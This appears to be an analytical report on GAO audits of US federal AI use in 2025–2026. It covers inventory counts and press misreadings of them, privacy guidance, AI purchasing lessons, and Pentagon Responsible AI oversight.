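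The reporting rules also changed between the two years. The Federal Chief Information Officers Council, a group of agencies' technology heads, issued new inventory instructions in August 2024. Officials at Energy and NASA told GAO that their totals fell because the instructions clarified the definition of research and development. Energy's fall from 178 entries to 79 is therefore not evidence that it gave up AI, and its generative AI entries rose.

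The total for the other nine agencies nearly tripled, from 360 to 1,013, so in this respect the rule change made the overall growth look smaller. Other changes may have made it look larger. Homeland Security's list more than quadrupled soon after the department began overhauling how it reviewed entries, and some of the additions could be older systems that it had missed. NASA's figures are a reason to interpret these lists cautiously. The agency reported 390 uses for fiscal year 2022, 33 in 2023 and 18 in 2024, and it is hard to believe that its use of AI fell by 95%.

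### Testing "AI use doubled"

Nextgov/FCW's *Agency AI use doubled in 2024, GAO finds* reported the totals correctly but misdescribed what they measure.

| Nextgov/FCW's account | What GAO reported |
|---|---|
| A "survey" of 11 agencies produced the totals | GAO counted entries in inventories that the agencies had sent to OMB |
| Health and Human Services had 271 AI systems "in place", and Veterans Affairs had 229 uses "in operation" | These totals include planned uses |
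| 61% of current federal AI uses support agencies' internal work | 61% is 171 of the 282 generative AI entries at these agencies |
| The majority of uses were still in the "initiated" phase | 84 of the 282 generative AI entries, or 30%, were in that phase |

The word "survey" suggests that GAO collected new information about what agencies were running. GAO interviewed officials at the 12 agencies about the difficulties they faced, but the totals did not come from those interviews. An agency could double its count by cleaning up its records, without starting to use any new systems.

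The word "use" is the more serious problem. Only 69 of the 282 generative AI entries, or 24%, were in operation. Another 75 were being acquired or developed, 46 were being tested, and eight had been retired or were being retired. GAO gave no such breakdown for the other 828 entries, so its report doesn't show how many of the 1,110 were in use. The story itself reported that most uses were at a preliminary stage, so it should not have described them as in operation.

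GAO encouraged the misreading by writing on its summary page that agencies' "use of generative AI increased ninefold" and, in a heading of the full report, that use "is escalating rapidly". In a 2026 summary, which HSToday reprinted in its coverage of an audit of AI purchasing, GAO wrote that agencies "reportedly more than doubled their use" of AI. A better headline for the July review would have been that the number of AI uses agencies listed had nearly doubled.

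Even that number is uncertain, because GAO found duplicates and empty fields in the inventories and judged them reliable enough only for a general overview. Nine of the 11 agencies had still not carried out GAO's 2023 recommendation to correct their inventories, and those nine supplied 1,092 of the 1,110 entries. Real growth is still the most likely explanation for much of the increase, especially in generative AI, which became widely available only in late 2022, but the inventories can't show how large that growth was.

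### Obstacles to using generative AI

Officials at 10 of the 12 agencies told GAO that existing federal policy might not account for generative AI or could get in the way of adopting it. Eight agencies had trouble getting enough computing power or other technical resources, and seven reported problems with funding. Three said waiting for federal security approval of cloud services had delayed purchases. Defense officials said a model could combine harmless pieces of its training data and reveal something classified.

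Agencies reported these obstacles themselves, and officials who want fewer rules or a bigger budget have a reason to cite rules and budgets as obstacles. GAO did not measure how much any obstacle had slowed adoption. Nextgov/FCW also linked the obstacles too closely when it reported that shortages of money and talent had hindered agencies in writing their AI policies. GAO listed those shortages separately, as obstacles to using and managing generative AI.

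All 12 agencies restricted generative AI in some way. The General Services Administration and DHS, for example, allowed staff to use commercial tools only with public information. Only two, Energy and OPM, told GAO that they used its AI Accountability Framework, published four years earlier, to guide their generative AI policies.

### Ninety-four requirements

GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025) lists 94 AI requirements that were current in July 2025, drawn from five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda. GAO included only requirements that had government-wide effects and called for ongoing or future work.

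Some duties apply to every agency the rules cover, such as preparing an inventory each year, having a chief AI officer and publishing an AI strategy by September 30, 2025. Others apply to a single office, and OMB alone has 15, including updating its guidance on AI use and purchasing every two years until 2037. The newest came from an order Trump signed in July 2025, which requires agencies to buy only large language models that meet his standards for truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

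Biden's revoked order alone contained more than 100 requirements, but the two totals are a poor guide to whether the burden on agencies has grown or shrunk. GAO's count of 94 excludes finished tasks and those that affect only one agency, and the requirements it includes range from routine administrative support to running a national research program.

The catalogue also doesn't show whether anyone is complying, because GAO did not check. Officials at OMB and OSTP, the White House science office, declined to meet the auditors. OSTP sent written comments, but OMB did not respond to the draft. These two offices write or coordinate much of federal AI policy, so their refusal to meet is a good example of the lack of cooperation Dodaro had complained about in April.

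### Four of 35 recommendations carried out

In the same report, GAO said that by July 2025 agencies had carried out four of the 35 recommendations from its 2023 audit of their AI inventories and plans. GAO's own table showed the same four in April 2026, with 31 still open.

| Recommendation | Number made | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the AI use case inventory | 15 | 0 |
| Plan to bring AI into line with Executive Order 13960, or retire it | 10 | 0 |
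| Review powers to regulate AI and send OMB a plan | 4 | 1 (Transportation) |
| Carry out government-wide duties | 6 | 3 (OPM 2, OMB 1) |

One of the four successes now seems doubtful. In July 2024, GAO closed its recommendation that OMB publish a policy roadmap because it judged that Executive Order 14110 served the purpose. Trump revoked that order six months later, but GAO still counts the recommendation as implemented. OPM's two closures both came from a single memorandum on programs that rotate staff between agencies.

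In March 2024, OMB issued the overdue guidance on using AI. GAO kept its recommendation about the guidance open because OMB had not given agencies the legally required template for their plans.

Most of the explanations in GAO's table date from the spring and summer of 2024, so some agencies may have done more than it shows. Energy and Interior had both promised to fix their inventories by the end of 2024, but GAO reported in July 2025 that neither had done so to its satisfaction.

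### Harris on AI at Veterans Affairs

Veterans Affairs also had not corrected its AI inventory when Carol Harris, a GAO director for information technology, testified about the department to a House subcommittee on September 15, 2025. Harris (2025) said in *Veterans Affairs* that the inventory had grown from 40 AI uses to 229 in a year. She also described obstacles that department officials had reported, including privacy rules that can stop the department from sharing information with other agencies. MeriTalk reported that Charles Worthington, the department's chief technology officer, said 82% of its AI uses came from its health care arm.

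Harris drew on the July review rather than a new audit of the department's AI. She recommended the AI Accountability Framework, but GAO had not tested any of the 229 uses against it. Her strongest evidence concerned the department's IT management in general. The department had not yet carried out 26 other GAO recommendations in that area, and its latest budget request called for 931 fewer full-time IT positions. With that record, the department may struggle to supervise its fast-growing list of AI projects, some of which affect medical care.

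FedScoop reported Harris's point that federal policy could hold back generative AI. Nextgov/FCW's list of its GAO stories has no headline about her testimony or the catalogue of 94 requirements. The catalogue would have helped Nextgov/FCW's readers more than another count of AI uses.

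## Audits of privacy, purchasing and defense AI in 2026

GAO mostly counted AI uses and requirements in its 2025 reports. In 2026 it looked more closely at three subjects: OMB's privacy guidance in March, agencies' AI purchases in April, and the Department of Defense's rules for responsible AI in October. The agencies accepted every recommendation on purchasing and defense, but OMB did not respond to the privacy audit. In a separate, non-AI review, agencies withheld records and two challenged GAO's right to investigate.

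### Privacy gaps in OMB's guidance

GAO began the privacy audit in July 2024, planning to check whether three agencies had done the privacy work that Biden's Executive Order 14110 required. Trump revoked the order six months later, so the auditors examined OMB's guidance instead, including the two memoranda of April 2025.

GAO measured the guidance against the views of 12 experts who met online for three days in January 2025. Three came from each of four groups: federal agencies, universities and research institutes, nonprofits, and industry. GAO used their discussion to list 10 risks, meaning ways AI could harm privacy, and 13 challenges, meaning obstacles to preventing that harm.

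One risk is that AI can identify people in a data set after an agency has removed their names. Suppose a health agency publishes records that give each patient's sex, date of birth and postal district, and one district has 5,000 female residents. An 80-year span contains about 29,000 birth dates, so most of these women will have one that no other woman in the district shares. Anyone with a second list that includes names and birth dates can match it to the records. People could do this before AI, but the experts warned that AI can combine far more data and do it faster. They also worried that AI could infer facts nobody disclosed, such as an illness, and that agencies could reuse data for purposes people never agreed to.

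GAO set aside three of the 13 challenges because it thought OMB could not reasonably be expected to address them in guidance. These were gaps in privacy law, the slow pace of legislation, and a widespread belief that privacy is unattainable. GAO compared the other 10 with five OMB documents.

| Challenge | Addressed | What GAO found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Staff skills | Fully | – |
| Protecting privacy at scale | Fully | – |
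| Testing models that hold sensitive data | Partly | How to avoid exposing the data during tests |
| Separating sensitive data from the rest | Partly | How to store data so that staff can isolate the sensitive part |
| Best practices | Partly | Clear rules for AI that agencies build themselves |
| Performance measures | Partly | Measures of AI's effect on privacy |
| Public understanding of AI | Partly | How to make sure people know what they are consenting to |
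| Protective technology | Partly | Which tools to use |
| Openness about the use of sensitive data | Partly | How to cover AI in privacy impact assessments |
| Trade-offs between privacy and performance | Partly | What to consider when weighing them |

Some secondary accounts confuse the number of challenges the panel identified with the 10 that GAO assessed. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*, for example, reports that the panel identified 10.

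The ratings assess only what OMB wrote, not what agencies did. OMB got full marks on skills because it told agencies to train staff and encouraged them to recruit technical talent, although GAO has reported a severe shortage of AI expertise for years. A "partly" rating is not evidence that any agency has exposed personal data.

GAO's criticism about risks is easier to verify, because OMB's memorandum on using AI states that its list of factors that can make AI risky leaves out other risks, including those to privacy. GAO recommended that OMB give agencies examples of known privacy risks to consider when they update their policies. It also recommended that OMB issue guidance, or help agencies share information, on the eight challenges it had only partly addressed. But OMB had told agencies to finish updating their policies by December 29, 2025, three months before the audit came out, so any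 examples would come too late for those updates.

GAO sent OMB its preliminary ratings and later the draft report, but OMB did not comment on either. The public therefore doesn't know whether OMB disputes the ratings or has other priorities. GAO listed both recommendations as open in April 2026.

The audit does not appear in Nextgov/FCW's list of its GAO stories. FedScoop reported it, as did the rival trade site MeriTalk in *OMB AI Guidance Needs Stronger Privacy Focus, GAO Says*.

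### Thirteen purchases and few shared lessons

Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis asked GAO to review how agencies buy AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 purchases: four each at Defense and Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs and two at the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying of common goods and services. Auditors read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials responsible. GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common any problem is.

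Officials at these agencies and at Commerce described the same six difficulties: finding technical experts, securing rights to data and intellectual property, slow contracting, writing clear requirements, testing, and predicting costs. Leaders at Veterans Affairs said that awarding a contract under the standard federal rules can take two years. By contrast, the vendor of GSA's building-maintenance software added a chatbot that GSA had not asked for.

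Army officials told GAO that they had received proposals for AI-enhanced targeting on the XM-30 combat vehicle with license fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year. The fees would have totaled more than $500 million a year (implying a fleet of roughly 1,700), on top of the cost of buying the vehicles. The Army turned the proposals down and is looking for cheaper licenses. GSA has tried to avoid a similar problem with USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several companies' chatbots. It is seeking to pay by use because it expects most employees to use the platform only lightly.

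Other buyers could use this kind of information, and OMB's 2025 memorandum on buying AI says agencies should share it through an online repository that GSA developed. None of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons to put there. Officials said their departments' policies did not require them to do so, and GAO confirmed this by reading the policies.

Individual teams had learned a good deal. Staff on Maven, a Defense project that finds potential targets in imagery, discovered that their early contracts were too vague to hold vendors to account, and wrote firmer requirements into later ones. But other teams let what they had learned go unrecorded:

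- **Veterans Affairs** tried a system called SoKat, which searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. The department dropped it in January 2023 because it was not enough of an improvement on existing tools to justify the extra cost. Staff wrote down no lessons, although the department has several other AI projects on suicide prevention.
- **The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)**, part of DHS, used a model to assess disaster damage from aerial images. Staff noticed that it struggled to tell types of dwelling apart and expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training data. They told the vendor but kept no record for other FEMA staff who might use the same contract.

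GAO recommended that each of the four agencies require its officials to collect lessons from AI purchases and submit them to the repository. All four agreed, and DHS said it would update its guidance by July 2026. GAO listed all four recommendations as open in April 2026, shortly after making them.

GAO based its finding on the policies in force in September 2025, three months before OMB's deadline for updating them. The agencies' agreement suggests they had not fixed the problem by then, but they were not yet late when GAO checked. GAO did not estimate what the missing lessons had cost. The repository will help only if buyers can find what they need in it, since a filing requirement could produce documents that nobody reads.

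### How Nextgov/FCW covered the purchasing audit

Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* reports the central finding accurately. It names the four agencies, covers all six difficulties and reports that the agencies accepted the recommendations. Near the top, it describes those recommendations as policy updates that address individual challenges in buying AI. But GAO made the same recommendation to each agency, and it concerned only collecting and sharing lessons, as the story explains further down.

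The story also suggests that executive branch guidance is expected to solve the lack of sharing. OMB had issued that guidance a year earlier, and GAO complained that the agencies weren't ready to follow it. The story also misquotes one word, saying GAO asked agencies to "systemically collect" lessons where GAO wrote "systematically".

The main weakness is that Nextgov/FCW leaves out details, including the 13 purchases and all prices. Its readers include contractors, who would have learned that officials find AI costs hard to understand, but not that the Army rejected a $300,000 license or that GSA would rather pay by use.

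### What a complete inventory entry leaves out

The purchasing audit also shows the limits of the AI use case inventories, including the one at DHS, where GAO had earlier found a cybersecurity tool wrongly listed as AI. A complete entry helps an auditor choose what to examine, but its answers may be wrong or out of date.

In February 2026, DHS officials told GAO that FEMA had retired the damage-assessment model and a tool that helped draft plans for reducing disaster risks, two of the four DHS systems in the audit. If a 2024 inventory listed either system as in use, that entry would have been out of date by then, even if it was complete and accurate when DHS wrote it.

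An inventory can still omit AI uses even if every field is filled in. GAO picked its civilian examples mostly from public inventories and news reports, but leaders at one agency told the auditors about a recent use that was not in the public inventory. No inventory field would have revealed that FEMA's model confused types of dwelling, because the staff who noticed the problem had not recorded it anywhere.

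### Responsible AI at the Department of Defense

The Department of Defense doesn't have to publish an inventory. According to GAO, defense officials said in February 2026 that the department had reported 378 AI use cases. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that officials acknowledged the real total is probably higher.

The department calls its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI." It adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, set out six tenets for applying them in 2021, and broke the work into 64 tasks in 2022. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes the guidance, and the military services and defense agencies carry it out.

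A Senate committee report asked GAO to examine how well this was working. GAO surveyed 10 parts of the department, including the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force, and asked each about one use of AI. EconoTimes reported these results:

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Requirements that matched the Responsible AI tenets | 4 said their system had none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 said yes, 3 did not know |
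| Operational risks | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Oversight bodies set out in guidance | 9 had created them or begun to |
| Oversight activities set out in guidance | 7 had taken steps |

The uncertainty about monitoring is worrying because some of the systems help find military targets. If an enemy changes how its vehicles look, which is a form of data drift, a model trained on older images may miss them or mistake something else for them.

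The four systems without matching requirements may still be safe, since their developers could have tested them under other rules. But without a written requirement, commanders and auditors have no agreed standard to hold the developer to. All the survey answers came from the department and date from June to August 2025, more than a year before GAO published them. GAO also warned that 10 cases can't represent the whole.

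Some obstacles were practical. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the audit at length, says the Marine Corps reported that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force said that vendors disclosed too little about the data or algorithms behind their proprietary models. Ariga had warned about the same problem in 2021.

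### Empty posts and a council that stopped meeting

The department's main forum for coordinating this work, the Responsible AI Working Council, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble getting examples of good practice from other components while it built its own oversight structure. The council has resumed meeting, but it has no charter defining who does what or how often it should meet, and GAO thinks it could lapse again.

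CDAO was also short of Responsible AI staff. A 2023 memo authorized 10 positions, including an AI ethicist, but the office had filled only three by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while CDAO was restructuring. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks from the 2022 plan remained unfinished. The shortage may explain part of that backlog, but the military services and defense agencies are responsible for many of the tasks, so more staff at CDAO would not be enough to clear it.

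The department's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI first" fighting force and sets new timelines for development. According to GAO, it also says Responsible AI should use models free of usage policies (the conditions AI companies place on their products) that might limit lawful military applications. CDAO must now bring existing AI policy into line with the strategy, so the tenets GAO used as its standard could change, much as Executive Order 14110 was revoked during the privacy audit.

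Defense News led its story on the audit with the unfilled posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). NPR focused on the systems themselves (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The survey supports NPR's headline for some of the 10 systems, but it can't show how often the department departs from its guidelines overall.

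### Why GAO turned to Congress

GAO recommended that CDAO give the council a charter and deal with the staffing shortage. The department agreed to both in an email. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026.

In an earlier audit, GAO had asked CDAO for a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The department partly agreed. In August 2024 it said it would assign job codes to the new AI roles by September 2026 but needed more money to finish the work. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further update. Until the department defines its AI workforce, it will struggle to say how many more AI workers it needs.

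GAO calls a request like this a "matter for congressional consideration", and Congress does not have to act on it. According to GAO's *Recommendations for Congress*, legislators can respond by passing a law or by holding hearings to draw attention to the problem. In 2013 GAO suggested that Congress consider strengthening consumer privacy law in response to new technology, and in March 2026 GAO reported that Congress still had not acted.

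### Withheld records and challenges to GAO's authority

GAO cannot make agencies follow its recommendations, and in 2026 it also had trouble getting the evidence for an audit. In September it published a review of data access by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* that GAO reviewed six agencies but could not determine how much access DOGE had to their systems or whether anyone had followed the security rules. Two of the agencies objected that GAO had no authority to investigate.

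An audit that ends this way leaves open whether the agencies did anything wrong. By contrast, Nextgov/FCW reported that GAO had found that Treasury officials missed security controls when they gave DOGE access.

An agency that refuses to cooperate can hamper GAO's audits of AI, some more than others. OMB's privacy guidance is public, so GAO could rate it without OMB's help. The defense audit relied much more on cooperation, because the Defense Department supplied all the figures on staffing, monitoring and use cases. If officials had refused to answer, GAO could have described the department's published policies but could not have determined whether anyone was following them.

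GAO's relations with OMB are also poor. Nextgov/FCW noted that OMB Director Russell Vought had pushed back against GAO before he issued guidance criticizing it. OMB must decide whether to act on the two privacy recommendations.

### Marinos's proposal to build on existing law

According to Nextgov/FCW, Nick Marinos, GAO's managing director for IT and cybersecurity, said that using existing channels for sharing cybersecurity information could help Congress pass AI safety policies into law faster. Legislators could extend a program that already has members and rules instead of designing a new one. That would partly address a complaint from experts on GAO's privacy panel that AI changes faster than Congress can legislate.

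A company that discovers attackers tampering with an AI model could warn others through a system like the one that CISA, the cybersecurity agency within DHS, runs for cyber threats. Such a system would do little for people wrongly denied benefits by a faulty model, because there is no attacker to warn others about. CISA may also have less capacity for new work. Nextgov/FCW reported that the agency had lost roughly a third of its staff, and House Democrats have asked GAO to find out what it can no longer do.
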